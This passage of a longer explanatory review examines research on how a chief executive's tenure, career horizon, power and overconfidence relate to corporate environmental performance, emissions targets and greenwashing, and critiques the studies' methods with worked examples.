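*CEO tenure and corporate social responsibility performance* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2019) studied US companies from 1999 to 2013 and found significantly better CSR performance early in a chief executive's tenure than later. The difference was larger at companies with more independent boards and at those where the executive could expect to stay employed for longer. It also grew in more recent years, as awareness of CSR increased.

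The difference in CSR between early and late tenure was larger at companies with independent boards, which favours the first account. If long-serving executives neglected CSR because nobody could dismiss them, an independent board should make the difference smaller. The difference may be larger because independent directors are harder to impress, so a new CEO has more to prove to them.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu also found that chief executives with better early CSR performance were less likely to leave the post. If those who perform badly tend to leave early, the ones who last fifteen years should look better than average. They look worse, which suggests that a typical executive's performance declines, if anything, by more than the comparison shows.

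*The impact of CEO tenure on corporate social and environmental performance*, a study of an emerging economy, found much the same pattern. The pattern was again stronger with more independent directors and longer expected employment, and it was also stronger in state-controlled companies.

Unlike these studies, which concern companies' actions, *CEO career concerns in early tenure and corporate social responsibility reporting* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines their reporting. It found that US companies reported more on corporate social responsibility when the chief executive was new. According to an article by George Mason University School of Business (2023), the study used 9,248 annual observations, and a decrease of one standard deviation in tenure was associated with up to 13.6% more disclosure. The link was stronger at companies that more analysts and journalists followed,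 which is consistent with new chief executives reporting to impress an audience.

Voluntary reporting seems to help new executives. Those who reported voluntarily gained more in pay, job security and reputation than long-serving executives who did the same. The researchers measured reputation by invitations to speak at major business conferences. Companies that disclosed more than average also went on to be more profitable, especially under new executives. The reports therefore seem to give investors some information about the quality of management, but a well-managed company can still exaggerate its emissions cuts.

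If new CEOs both do more for the environment and disclose more about it, the gap between disclosure and performance could widen or narrow over their tenure, depending on which falls faster. Neither American study shows which happens.

### A late peak in Britain

Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz (2023), in *Do CEO career dynamics matter in environmental management?*, expected chief executives to arrive full of enthusiasm for the environment and soon lose it. They studied large listed British companies outside finance from 2003 to 2016. One of their measures was the share of eight policies and practices that a company had adopted, such as an environmental management team or a policy on eco-design. The other was a rating agency's environmental score. They fitted an equation of this form:

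environmental measure = β₀ + β₁ × tenure + β₂ × tenure² + β₃ × career horizon + controls

They found a positive β₁ and a negative β₂, so the measures rose with tenure and later fell. They took this to confirm that executives lose interest shortly after starting.

Their coefficients suggest otherwise. For the policy measure, with all controls included, β₁ is 0.0152 and β₂ is −0.000455, which puts the peak at 0.0152 ÷ (2 × 0.000455), or about 17 years. Most other versions of the equation put it later, one at about 26 years. The average chief executive in the sample had served only 6.2 years, so the great majority were still on the rising part of the curve. On these figures, Rowe's company would have about one more of the eight policies after his fifteen years than when he started.

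In another test, Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz predicted better results in an executive's first three years and worse ones from the ninth year on. Most versions of the test showed no clear difference, and the few that did showed the opposite of what they had predicted.

The British result therefore conflicts with the American ones. This may be partly because policies accumulate. Companies seldom abolish an eco-design policy once they adopt it, so an executive who stays collects more of them without necessarily doing more each year. Companies were also adopting such policies in these years whoever ran them, so the number of policies would rise along with an executive's tenure. Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz say they adjusted for the year, which would remove a trend common to all companies but not the effect of some companies adopting policies faster than others. Long-serving executives may also take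 more care because they have their own environmental record to protect.

### Breaking the rules and getting caught

The strongest claims against long-serving executives come from China. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied family-controlled companies from 2012 to 2019 in *CEO tenure and environmental fraud for listed family firms*. They define "environmental fraud" as any failure to comply with environmental law, whether or not anyone lied. They found 65 cases in 7,004 annual observations, including illegal sewage discharges, excessive exhaust gases and projects that failed an environmental assessment.

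Official records show only the breaches that somebody caught. Suppose companies with new chief executives break the rules in 2% of years and inspectors catch half of the breaches, while companies with long-serving chief executives break them in 4% of years and inspectors catch a quarter. Both groups would have a breach on record in 1% of years, and a researcher who counts records would see no difference between them.

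Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this with a bivariate probit, a method that estimates two equations together. One gives each company a propensity to break the rules, and the other gives a propensity to get caught if it does. Both include tenure, and both include a random term for everything the researchers couldn't observe. The model treats a company as an offender on record only if both propensities are above zero, so

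P(breach on record) = P(company breaks the rules) × P(it gets caught, if it breaks them)

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the actual pattern of penalties most likely.

To estimate two probabilities from one record, the method needs factors that affect only one of them. In the main model, a company's share returns affect how closely regulators watch it but not whether it pollutes. If regulators watch a group of companies so closely that they catch nearly every breach, any difference there between new and long-serving executives must come from conduct. In a group that regulators mostly ignore, a difference could come from conduct or concealment, so comparing the two groups separates the two causes.

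This depends on the assumption, which could fail if a company in financial trouble both neglects its filters and attracts inspectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report similar results when they allow financial performance to affect both sides.

In one study, companies with longer-serving chief executives broke the rules more and got caught less. This pattern appeared where the chief executive belonged to the family, but not where the family had hired an outsider. Among companies that reported their environmental spending, each extra year of tenure was associated with about 10% less spending, though this test had only 386 observations.

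Chief executives of companies with a breach on record had served for 4.47 years on average, and the others for 4.36, a difference of about six weeks. This difference could arise if long-serving executives broke more rules and hid the breaches better, or if tenure had no effect, so the finding depends almost entirely on the model.

The model estimates a correlation between its two random terms. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, but the published figure is 6.1 in the main results and higher in the others. This may be a transformed value that some statistical software prints. If so, the estimated correlation is almost exactly 1, which suggests that the model could barely separate breaking the rules from getting caught.

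### What independent directors change

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also asked whether independent directors make a difference. Their coefficients give

effect of tenure on breaking the rules = 0.035 − 0.537 × share of independent directors

The average share was 37.5%, which makes the effect 0.035 − 0.201, or about −0.17. Taken literally, long tenure therefore goes with fewer breaches at a company with an average board, the reverse of the main finding. The effect is harmful only if fewer than about 7% of directors are independent. (Some researchers subtract the average from such a variable before using it. If these did, the sign changes at about 44% instead.)

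The matching equation for getting caught is less encouraging:

effect of tenure on getting caught = −0.453 + 0.366 × share of independent directors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that long-serving executives are more likely to get caught when the board is more independent. Their figures show only that these executives' advantage over newer ones shrinks, and that they are still less likely to get caught even if every director is independent.

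American companies with independent boards showed a bigger drop in CSR performance between early and late tenure, whereas in China such boards seem to restrain long-serving executives. Both findings could be true if independent directors push new executives to do more than the law requires and stop long-serving ones from doing less.

The result for heavy industry matters most for Rowe. In the most polluting industries, which include cement, the effect of tenure on breaking the rules was close to zero (0.267 − 0.284 = −0.017). Wang, Zhang and colleagues think regulators, journalists and the public watch these industries too closely for a long-serving executive to get away with many violations.

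### Power and greenwashing

None of the five studies designed to test tenure compares a company's claims with its conduct. Four measure only conduct: the American and emerging-economy studies of CSR performance, the British study of environmental management and the Chinese study of violations. The fifth, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, measures how much companies report but not whether it is true. In the Griffith data, companies with longer-serving chief executives were less likely to have an emissions target, which is also a measure of claims but not of their accuracy.

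Executives tend to gain power the longer they stay in the post, and some researchers have studied whether that power is linked to less reliable environmental claims. Wang, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Blinded by power*, used 15,318 observations of Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2023 and found more greenwashing where managers had more power. Part of the effect came from a focus on short-term results. The link was stronger where senior managers had political connections, and weaker where they had worked on environmental matters or abroad. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling* reports a similar result for US companies.

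The entrenchment account predicts this, but a CEO can be powerful without long tenure. If Pickard chaired her board and owned a tenth of the shares, she would be powerful in her first month. Some indexes of power, including the one in the 41-country study of emissions, count long tenure alongside pay and share ownership. *Blinded by power* doesn't give its measure of power in the abstract, so the greenwashing it found may have little to do with years served.

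Power may also affect the kind of claim a company makes. Wukich (2020), in *The impact of CEO power on different measures of environmental disclosure*, examined more than 2,200 US companies and separated disclosures about effort from disclosures about results. Power's relationship with disclosure varied by kind, and Wukich describes powerful chief executives as suppressing the most comparable information about outcomes. If long tenure works like power, Rowe's annual report might still describe his commitment to cleaner kilns but drop its table of dust emissions. Investors would then have less to check, even if everything in the report were true.

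The entrenchment account also assumes that fear of dismissal restrains executives. Cornelli and colleagues found lower environmental scores at companies where dismissal was more likely, which suggests that job security can help executives invest in projects that take a long time to produce results. If entrenchment makes claims less reliable, it may do so mainly by giving the executive more control over what the company publishes.

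### Separating time served from time left

Someone who became chief executive at 50 and has served for ten years is now 60. If she retires at 65, she has five years left. In general,

age at appointment + years served + years left = retirement age

Once a researcher assumes a retirement age, any two of a CEO's age at appointment, tenure and career horizon determine the third, so a regression can't estimate a separate linear effect for each.

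One theory of environmental scores is that a company's score drops by a point for every year its chief executive has served, and nothing else matters. Another is that years served don't matter, but the score rises by a point for every year the executive has left and by another for every year of age at appointment. Rowe and Pickard both have five years left, but he took the job at 45 and she took it at 60. Both theories put his company 15 points below hers, the first because he has served 15 years longer and the second because he was 15 years younger when he started. The theories also agree about every other pair of executives, so no amount of data could show which is right.

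Researchers get around this by leaving out one of the three variables, which assumes that it has no effect. Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz included years served and years left until age 70, but left out age at appointment. Their estimate for career horizon therefore compares executives who have served equally long but started at different ages. The estimate was positive but small, with ten more years before retirement associated with about 0.15 more policies out of eight. In the main version of the equation, it was not statistically significant once they included all their controls.

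A second test grouped executives by years left. Before adjusting for tenure, companies whose executives had the most time left had about 1.5 fewer of the eight policies than those whose executives had the least. After the adjustment, the difference fell to between 0.4 and 0.8. Much of the apparent effect of time left was therefore associated with time served, and the remaining difference had the opposite sign to the main estimate.

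Wang, Zhang and colleagues added the executive's age and the product of age and tenure to their model. Long tenure was more strongly linked to breaking the rules among older executives than among younger ones. The researchers attribute this to shorter career horizons, but like the British researchers, they left out age at appointment.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu tested whether the effect of tenure depended on how long an executive could expect to stay employed. They found a stronger effect among executives with more time left and concluded that both reputation and career horizon matter. This is nearly the opposite of the Chinese result, in which tenure mattered more for executives with less time left. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute newcomers' fuller reporting to career concerns, but their abstract gives no separate estimate for career horizon. Newcomers usually have more years ahead of them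 than the people they replace, so some of that fuller reporting may reflect their longer career horizon.

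## Whether a missed environmental target costs the executive anything

The horizon problem depends on an executive getting credit when she announces a target and any blame for missing it later, when somebody else may be in charge. If Joan Pickard would suffer nothing for missing a 2030 target even if she were still chief executive, she would have no need to choose a date after her retirement, and a 40-year-old with decades of work ahead could make empty promises just as safely.

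Nobody can yet check promises for 2030 or 2050. Many companies, however, set targets that fell due in 2020.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies that had reported an emissions target to CDP, the largest collector of companies' climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. Together the companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

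Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (about 9%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) "disappeared", meaning the researchers could find no outcome.

The true failure rate is between 9%, if all of those 320 companies met their targets, and 39%, if none did. It is probably well above 9%, because companies that met their targets would have little reason to hide it. Some targets are dropped from company reports. Finnair's financial statements, for example, did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

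Companies that missed their targets rarely drew attention to it. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the working paper behind the study, Lu, Kim and Jiang found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged that the company had not fully met its target, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". The researchers found no press releases about a failure. Journalists covered three of the 88 companies, all of which had already acknowledged the failure in their reports, and none of the targets that disappeared.

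The press covered successes little more than failures. The researchers found 14 articles about companies that met their targets, six of them linked to the companies' own press releases. Journalists seem to have ignored the outcomes of targets in general, rather than been lenient about failures. The companies that missed their targets had disclosed this to CDP, but few people looked.

The researchers found no significant change in a company's share price, press coverage, environmental ratings or number of environmental proposals from shareholders after it missed a target. If the 30-point penalty in the toy model applied only to the 3 companies in 88 whose failure reached the news, the expected penalty would be about one point, even for an executive certain to still be in the job when the target came due.

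### Whether the penalty is absent or only hidden

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the sample was too small to show one. Jiang and colleagues later acknowledged that their share-price test covered only 90 companies. In their newer data, a company's share price typically moves by about 4% over five days for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Averaged over 90 companies, that leaves a standard error of

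4% ÷ √90 ≈ 0.4%

The researchers could have reliably detected only an average fall in company value of 0.8% or more, which is $80 million for a company worth $10 billion. Investors could have imposed a penalty half that size without the researchers detecting it.

These outcomes also concern the company. The study didn't test whether boards dismissed chief executives or cut their bonuses after a missed emissions target. Boards do seem to react to missed earnings targets, which earlier research links to smaller bonuses and more departures.

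Some evidence suggests that a poor environmental or social record can hurt an executive personally. *Greenwashing* (2024), a working paper on US companies, cites Burke, who found that critical press coverage of a company's ESG record is a likely catalyst for dismissing the chief executive. It also cites Dai and colleagues, who found that chief executives were more likely to leave after their company's ESG performance declined, and that this performance affected their chances of finding a new job and their pay in it. Neither study was about missed targets, but both suggest that executives suffer when people notice bad conduct. If so, the executives who missed their 2020 targets were protected because hardly anybody noticed.

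The 320 companies whose targets disappeared may also include those that would have faced the largest penalties, since companies that expected the most trouble had the most reason to go quiet. A study of the 88 that reported a failure would then find a smaller penalty than the silent companies would have faced.

### Replacing a target before it falls due

A company that is falling behind can also change its target before it officially misses it. Suppose Dennis Rowe's company promised in 2020 to cut its emissions by 20% in five years, or 4 percentage points a year. By 2024 it has cut them by only 8% and is certain to miss the target. Rowe then replaces the promise with a cut of 30% in fifteen years, also counted from 2020. The new target looks tougher, but it requires only 2 points a year, so a cut of 8% after four years is on schedule.

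Callery and Kim call such changes "deceptive" and found them most often at companies whose original targets were either small or large. This fits their idea of two competing pressures, because investors push hardest against small targets and companies worry most about reaching large ones.

In an earlier conference paper, *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management*, Callery and Kim (2023) found that roughly half of active carbon targets changed before their target year. On average, companies that changed their targets went on to emit more, especially if the new target required a smaller cut each year. Some changes will have been honest responses to a merger or a better estimate. Even so, a researcher who waits until the deadline to count failures will overlook many companies that were on course to miss their original targets.

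Callery and Kim's finding that press scrutiny goes with fewer deceptive changes is hard to explain unless companies expect exposure to cost them something.

Trellis (2026), a trade publication, reports that several companies cut emissions more slowly than expected in 2025, and that companies are pushing targets back because government policies don't match net zero expectations. An executive who keeps a promise may also face penalties. Jiang and colleagues note that shareholders have pressed BP and Shell to retreat from their emissions targets, and that the American retailer Tractor Supply dropped its target after public pressure.

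### Whether distant targets are emptier than near ones

In their study of 2,417 announcements, Jiang and colleagues found no sign that investors cared less about distant targets than about near ones. Share prices fell by an average of 0.20% after announcements of targets for 2030 or earlier and by 0.27% after announcements of later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The fall should have been smaller for later targets if distant promises were mostly empty, so investors apparently expected both kinds of target to cost money.

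Some research suggests that companies with more distant targets make more progress on emissions. Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer found that companies with longer target periods made larger emissions cuts. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* reports on a 2025 lecture by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk, who compared companies' pledges with their progress. The average company cut emissions at a rate 5.8 percentage points below what its pledge required, but companies with longer-term pledges fell less far behind.

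Kacperczyk's result may be partly arithmetic. Suppose two cement companies each cut emissions by 1 point a year. One promised 20% in five years and falls short by 3 points a year. The other promised 30% in fifteen years and falls short by 1, so it looks more reliable even though both made the same cuts. This can't explain what Dahlmann and colleagues found, because they looked at the cuts themselves. A company that means to replace all its kilns needs a long target period, so serious plans may come with later dates.

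Their result doesn't contradict Callery and Kim's either. A company that chooses a fifteen-year target at the outset may be planning a large investment, whereas one that switches to fifteen years when a five-year target is about to expire is probably trying to avoid failure. A researcher who records only the length of the current target can't distinguish the two companies.

Companies' long-term targets tend to be more demanding than their near-term ones. LSE describes a 2025 assessment that compared the targets of more than 550 companies with the emissions cuts needed to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. About three-quarters of the companies fell short for 2027–28 and for 2035, compared with 56% for 2050. We would expect this pattern if executives found distant promises easy to make, but also if companies needed time to replace their equipment.

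### What follows a promise of net zero by 2050

In an LSE working paper, Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter asked whether companies change what they do after adopting a long-term net zero target. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at companies that adopted a target with the change over the same period at companies that didn't. If, for example, adopters cut emissions by 6% in the three years after their announcement and similar companies without a target cut theirs by 5%, the researchers would attribute only the extra percentage point to the target.

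Dietz and Hastreiter found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts, but most of their estimates suggested lower emissions and were consistent with gradual reductions. Emissions data are noisy and often omit much of what suppliers and customers emit, so a modest effect would be hard to confirm.

They also found that basic climate management practices, such as board oversight of climate policy, spread among all companies, which narrowed the difference between those with targets and those without. Companies that adopted targets did improve on some more demanding practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios or disclosing an internal carbon price, a charge a company applies to its own emissions when evaluating investments. These improvements often began before the company adopted its target.

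That timing makes the results harder to interpret, because the method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the target. If Pickard's company began pricing carbon in 2024 and promised net zero in 2026, the promise can't have caused the carbon price. The board may have decided in 2024 to take climate change more seriously, and that decision may have led to both.

Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that long-term net zero targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative", and that they formalise a shift that may already be under way. This is evidence against most such promises being pure talk, since an executive who only wanted praise wouldn't need to begin scenario planning before setting a target. But scenario planning and a carbon price that nobody applies cost far less than physical investments such as a kiln.

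Jiang and colleagues also found small average effects across targets of all dates. In their broadest comparison, emissions relative to revenue fell by about 8% of a standard deviation after a company announced a target. When they matched each company with three similar ones that hadn't announced a target, the average fall was no longer statistically significant.

### What the executive gains from promising

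Rewards for setting environmental targets are easier to find than penalties for missing them. After companies publicised their 2020 targets, they received wide, favourable coverage and better ratings, but almost nothing was said about the results.

Shareholders react slightly negatively to announcements of environmental targets. Only 53.5% of the announcements that Jiang and colleagues studied came with a negative return, so an executive has almost an even chance of seeing the share price beat the market that week. The average fall was larger in the materials industries, which include cement, at 0.67%.

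Part of the reward to shareholders may come later. Jiang and colleagues examined 29 events related to US plans to require companies to disclose climate information. Share prices fell by an average of 0.13% at companies that had already announced targets and 0.62% at the others. The targets seem to act as insurance against future regulation. That regulation may come after the executive has left, which complicates the assumption that promises are rewarded early. The executive receives praise early but, if they still hold shares, may have to wait for some of the financial benefit.

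*Greenwashing* looked for benefits to the chief executive personally. The researchers used a machine learning model to pick out positive statements about a company's own environmental record and plans in 107,464 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors and analysts. They ranked companies by how much of this talk they produced, and by how many environmental incidents the data firm RepRisk had collected from the media and other public sources. The two percentile ranks make up the score:

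greenwashing score = (talk percentile + incident percentile) ÷ 100

A company at the 80th percentile for talking about the environment on its calls and the 60th for incidents scores 1.4, while one that never mentions the environment scores zero, however much it pollutes.

After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, chief executives of companies with higher scores were less likely to be forced out the following year, and their dismissal was less closely tied to poor operating results. Three rating agencies gave these companies higher environmental ratings the year after, and the chief executives' wealth depended less on the share price. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a return on assets 0.9 percentage points lower the following year. The researchers conclude that executives greenwash to protect their jobs and pay at shareholders' expense.

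The results were stronger when the researchers used only the prepared remarks from each call, and weaker when they used only the answers to analysts' questions. This suggests that some of the talk is deliberate, because executives can polish prepared remarks more easily than answers.

The finding on dismissals is less certain than it sounds. The dismissal data end in 2019, only about four years after the Paris agreement, and boards dismiss few chief executives in any year. The study also mainly compares companies with each other rather than with themselves over time. Utilities, which had the highest scores of any industry, may be slower to dismiss their chief executives for reasons unrelated to the environment. Executives who already feel secure in their jobs may also be freer to talk about wind farms on earnings calls. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

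### Bonuses and easy targets

Tying a bonus to a target is the most direct way to penalize an executive for missing it, because she loses the money while she is still in the job. This works only if the target is hard to reach.

Lenihan and Brennan (2023), in *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans*, collected the targets in S&P 500 companies' bonus plans for 2014. Seventy-three companies tied part of the chief executive's bonus to measurable sustainability targets, 211 in total. On average, the companies set these targets 14.6% below what they had achieved the year before. If Pickard's company had replaced 10,000 tonnes of coal with waste fuel last year, a typical target for this year would be 8,540 tonnes, so she could replace less coal than last year and still earn that part of the bonus.

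The sustainability targets were significantly easier than the financial targets in the same plans. Utilities and energy companies, which face strict environmental rules, set easier sustainability targets than companies in other industries.

Even so, executives met only 65% of the sustainability targets, which is surprisingly low for targets set below the previous year's results. Some companies may have set much harder targets than the average suggests, or results may swing a lot from year to year. Lenihan and Brennan also counted customer satisfaction, workplace diversity and safety, so many of the targets had nothing to do with the environment. Many more companies have adopted such bonuses since 2014.

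Most American companies that reward executives for sustainability do so through the annual bonus. That bonus can reward Pickard for the coal she replaces this year, but it can't penalize her for missing net zero in 2050.

Researchers disagree about whether these bonuses help. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with ESG-linked pay were more likely to announce emissions targets, and that emissions fell significantly afterwards only at companies with such pay. *Greenwashing* reports that companies with higher greenwashing scores were more likely to have environmental pay, and suggests that such pay may encourage executives to greenwash. But the study used each year's greenwashing to predict the next year's pay, so the result could equally mean that boards add environmental bonuses after a year of greenwashing.

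The two findings can also both be true. If a bonus rewards targets and ratings as well as emissions cuts, an executive has reason both to announce more and to do more, and the gap between announcements and action could widen or narrow.

### What is left for career horizon to explain

If the penalty for missing a target is close to zero for everyone, an executive avoids little by leaving before the target date. Career horizon could still affect how much she invests, as Yu, Qiu and Qiao's study of Chinese companies suggests. It could therefore widen the gap between her promises and her actions without changing the promises.

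The evidence on rewards suggests that executives with more time left in their careers make more promises. If green talk makes dismissal less likely, it is worth more to a 50-year-old with fifteen years of salary to protect than to a 64-year-old who is leaving next spring. Praise is also valuable to someone looking for another job. Together, these rewards would help explain why Griffith University's researchers found fewer emissions targets at companies with older chief executives.

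The penalty for missing a target could grow. The European rules that took effect in September 2026 let regulators challenge unsupported promises to consumers as soon as a company makes them. Campaigners and journalists may also watch the 2030 deadline more closely than they watched 2020. If executives expect this, those who plan to still be in the job in 2030 have more to fear from an empty promise for that year than those who will have retired. Career horizon could then begin to affect promises in the way the horizon problem predicts.

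Researchers could use the 2020 targets to test whether the prospect of blame keeps executives honest. They would need to find out, for each of the 1,041 companies, whether the chief executive who announced the target was still in charge when it fell due. If the prospect of blame has this effect, targets should have failed or disappeared more often at companies where that person had left. A new chief executive may drop a predecessor's target simply because she has a different strategy, so the comparison wouldn't be perfect.

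## Whether the executive believes the claim, and whether the executive or the company explains it

An executive who makes a promise that fails may have lied, or may have believed every word. Suppose Joan Pickard announces in 2026 that her company will cut its emissions by 25% by 2030, and it manages 15%. The shortfall of 10 percentage points has two parts:

claim − result = (claim − private forecast) + (private forecast − result)

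Suppose a CEO claims her company will achieve a 25% environmental improvement, and it achieves 15%. If she privately expected 25%, the whole shortfall is honest error. If she expected 17%, 8 points of the shortfall were deception and 2 were error. Outsiders can see the claim and eventually the result, but not what she expected, so researchers have looked for signs of deception in executives' language.

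### Truthful and deceptive letters

Hofmann and Zacherl, in *Greenwashing and CEO integrity*, studied companies in the HDAX, an index of 99 large and medium-sized German companies, from 2015 to 2020. They first examined the letter to shareholders that the chief executive signs in each annual report. Earlier research suggested that deceptive executives appeal more to general knowledge and use more extremely positive words, but mention shareholder value less and use fewer words that express anxiety. A letter scores 2 on each of these four measures if it falls on the deceptive side of the median and 1 otherwise, so totals run from 4 to 8. Hofmann and Zacherl classed the third of chief executives with the highest totals as deceptive and the third with the lowest as truthful.

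They then counted each company's "green tweets" (Twitter posts containing at least one environmental word) and compared the counts with the yearly change in its carbon emissions. Companies whose emissions rose more posted more green tweets if their chief executive was deceptive, and fewer if the chief executive was truthful.

The effects are small for an ordinary company. Hofmann and Zacherl report that a rise in emissions of one standard deviation goes with almost one more green tweet a month under a deceptive chief executive and about two fewer under a truthful one. But the standard deviation is 168 percentage points because of a few extreme cases, including a company whose emissions rose by more than 1,300% in a year (perhaps because it bought another company or started counting more sources). Half of the observations lie between a 12% fall in emissions and a 6% rise. Under a deceptive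 chief executive, a company at the top of that range would post about one more green tweet a year than a company at the bottom.

When Hofmann and Zacherl compared each company only with itself, the rise in tweets under deceptive executives almost disappeared, but the difference between the two groups remained. In this comparison, companies with truthful executives tweet less when emissions rise, while companies with deceptive executives tweet about as much as before. An honest but optimistic executive's company might also keep tweeting as before if she saw a bad year as temporary.

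### Whether readers see through it

Hofmann and Zacherl conclude that investors and rating agencies detect the deceptive executives. When these executives' companies posted one standard deviation more green tweets, their share prices did 0.20% worse than expected over three days, which is €20 million for a company worth €10 billion. Their environmental ratings also did worse. Under truthful executives, the same increase in tweets went with a share price gain of 0.006%, or about €600,000 for the same company, which is weak evidence that investors value their tweets. After 30 days, there was no significant relationship with share prices in either direction.

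*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), a working paper, suggests the opposite. It examined 228,912 transcripts of conference calls held between 2002 and 2019 by US companies that the Environmental Protection Agency monitors. It counted vague, evasive or emotional wording within a 20-word window around each environmental term, and found more of it at companies that released more toxic chemicals relative to their sales. Among companies with similar pollution, those with more deceptive wording had higher share returns for a time, attracted more money from green funds and received better environmental ratings. Some of these rewards faded as better information came out.

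Both results may be right, because one concerns how often a company mentions the environment and the other concerns how evasively it does so. But the American result makes it hard to rely on readers as a safeguard.

The timing in *Strategic Environmental Deception* is also some evidence of intent. Wording was most deceptive during the year of the pollution and the first half of the next, when outsiders knew little about the company's actual releases. An executive who believed her claims would correct them when she learned the figures, whether or not outsiders had seen them. However, she might learn the figures only shortly before outsiders do.

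Both teams built their measures on the same earlier work by Larcker and Zakolyukina, so both can mistake sincere enthusiasm for deception. Pickard, for example, is sincerely delighted with her kilns and not worried about them. If she writes a letter full of superlatives and no anxiety, it will fall on the deceptive side in two of the four German categories, whether or not its claims are true. The "deceptive" third may therefore include many overconfident people. Hofmann and Zacherl got broadly similar results with a second method that counts negative emotion, rather than extreme cheerfulness, as a sign of deception. That is reassuring, though they were still inferring honesty from word counts.

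The same person can also move from error to deception. Malmendier and Tate describe work by Schrand and Zechman, who found that overconfident executives were more likely to misstate earnings unintentionally at first, which can give them a reason to do so deliberately later. Pickard may believe her 25% figure in 2026. By 2028, with two kilns finished instead of four, she may no longer believe it but still tell investors that the company is on track, because admitting the delay would expose her earlier mistake.

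### Remedies for error and for deception

A penalty deters people only if they expect to incur it. In the toy model, an executive gains 10 points of praise for announcing a target and loses 30 if she misses it while still in office. A liar who knows she will miss the target and still be in the job expects to lose all 30 points, so she keeps quiet. An overconfident executive who will also miss it in office, but sees only a 10% chance of that, expects to lose 3 points, so she makes the promise. The penalty would have to exceed 100 points to stop her.

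Delayed pay works in a similar way. If the board offers Pickard $1 million in 2030 on condition that emissions have fallen by 25%, and she thinks there is a 5% chance of this, the offer is worth only $50,000 to her, so she will argue for an easier target. If she is overconfident and thinks the chance is 90%, she will accept the target and may then miss it. Delayed pay therefore discourages executives from making promises they doubt, but does little to prevent overoptimistic promises they sincerely believe.

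Boards seem to pay overconfident executives differently, though this doesn't make the executives' forecasts more accurate. Researchers disagree about how the pay differs. One theory is that boards exploit these executives by paying them in options, which the executives overvalue. *Overconfidence and Incentive Compensation* (2014) proposes instead that overconfident executives need stronger incentives, and reports that the evidence fits this explanation better. Otto, whose work Malmendier and Tate summarise, found that such executives received smaller share grants and fewer bonuses.

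If an executive is honestly mistaken, somebody has to challenge her forecast before the announcement to correct it, and Su and Sauerwald's finding on expert directors suggests that this can help. An executive who is lying already knows her real chances, so a challenge won't improve her forecast, but it may expose her if the directors have their own sources of information. If everything they see comes through her office, she can tell them the same story she tells the public.

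When a board can't tell which problem it has, it could require an independent expert to review the plan, as the new European consumer rules do for future-dated claims. The expert judges whether the plan supports the claim, so nobody needs to establish what Pickard believed. Liability for deliberate deception covers fewer cases, because a prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the claim was false.

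### Why executives hold on to their options

Much of the evidence about sincere error depends on the option-based measure, and Kaplan and colleagues list several innocent reasons for holding options:

- An executive who doesn't much mind risk may wait in order to postpone the tax.
- She may have hedged her shareholding by other means, so that the options are no longer a gamble.
- The board may forbid her to exercise them, since some companies require executives to keep their shares and options until retirement or beyond.
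- She may know, correctly, that the shares are undervalued.

They also cite research by Phua and others on a fifth possibility, that an executive who keeps much of his own wealth tied to the company can persuade employees and suppliers to commit to it too. Dennis Rowe might keep his options because selling them would alarm the staff.

The board's rules are a particular problem for environmental studies because a board that makes executives hold their options until retirement may also insist on careful emissions reports. Researchers would then class the executive as overconfident, find her reports accurate, and attribute their accuracy to her confidence rather than to the board.

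Malmendier and Tate report that private information and other factors either don't drive the overconfidence measure or don't predict the same corporate decisions as overconfidence does. Those decisions were investments and mergers, so their defence of the measure doesn't necessarily apply to claims about emissions.

Kaplan and colleagues had unusually direct evidence about executives' personalities from the consulting firm ghSMART, which had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each and graded them on 30 characteristics. Sixty-seven of the candidates went on to run public companies, and nine of those counted as overconfident on the Longholder test, which is based on holding options into their final year. The nine scored lower on analytical skill, listening, openness to criticism and sticking to commitments, among other things. Psychologists have found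 several of these traits in overconfident people, so the results partly support the test. They also suggest that an executive could miss her emissions targets because she is bad at sticking to commitments, whether or not she overrates herself.

One group had nine people, so one or two individuals could account for much of any of these differences. The interviewers also never graded overconfidence itself. The results were even weaker for the 67% threshold, a version of the measure that needs less detailed data.

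Asking executives for forecasts would be more direct. In a survey that Malmendier and Tate describe, American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Researchers could ask chief executives in confidence for similar ranges for their own companies' emissions, and compare the answers with what the companies announce. This would measure the two parts of the shortfall separately.

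### When the same kind of text measures both sides

Some researchers infer overconfidence from optimistic language, and some infer greenwashing from it. A study that did both could find a link where none exists. Suppose two chief executives, Pickard and Rowe, are equally confident and their companies' kilns pollute equally, but Pickard's communications department writes more optimistically. The study would rate Pickard as more overconfident based on her annual report and her company as a greenwasher based on its sustainability report, when only the writing style differs.

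Several studies rely on text for at least one side of the comparison.

| Study | How it measures the executive | How it measures claims or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Sauerwald | Overconfidence (method not given in the abstract) | Tone of CSR reports, against CSR performance |
| Park, Byun and Choi | Optimistic words in the annual report | CSR activities |
| Hofmann and Zacherl | Words in the letter to shareholders | Number of green tweets, against emissions |

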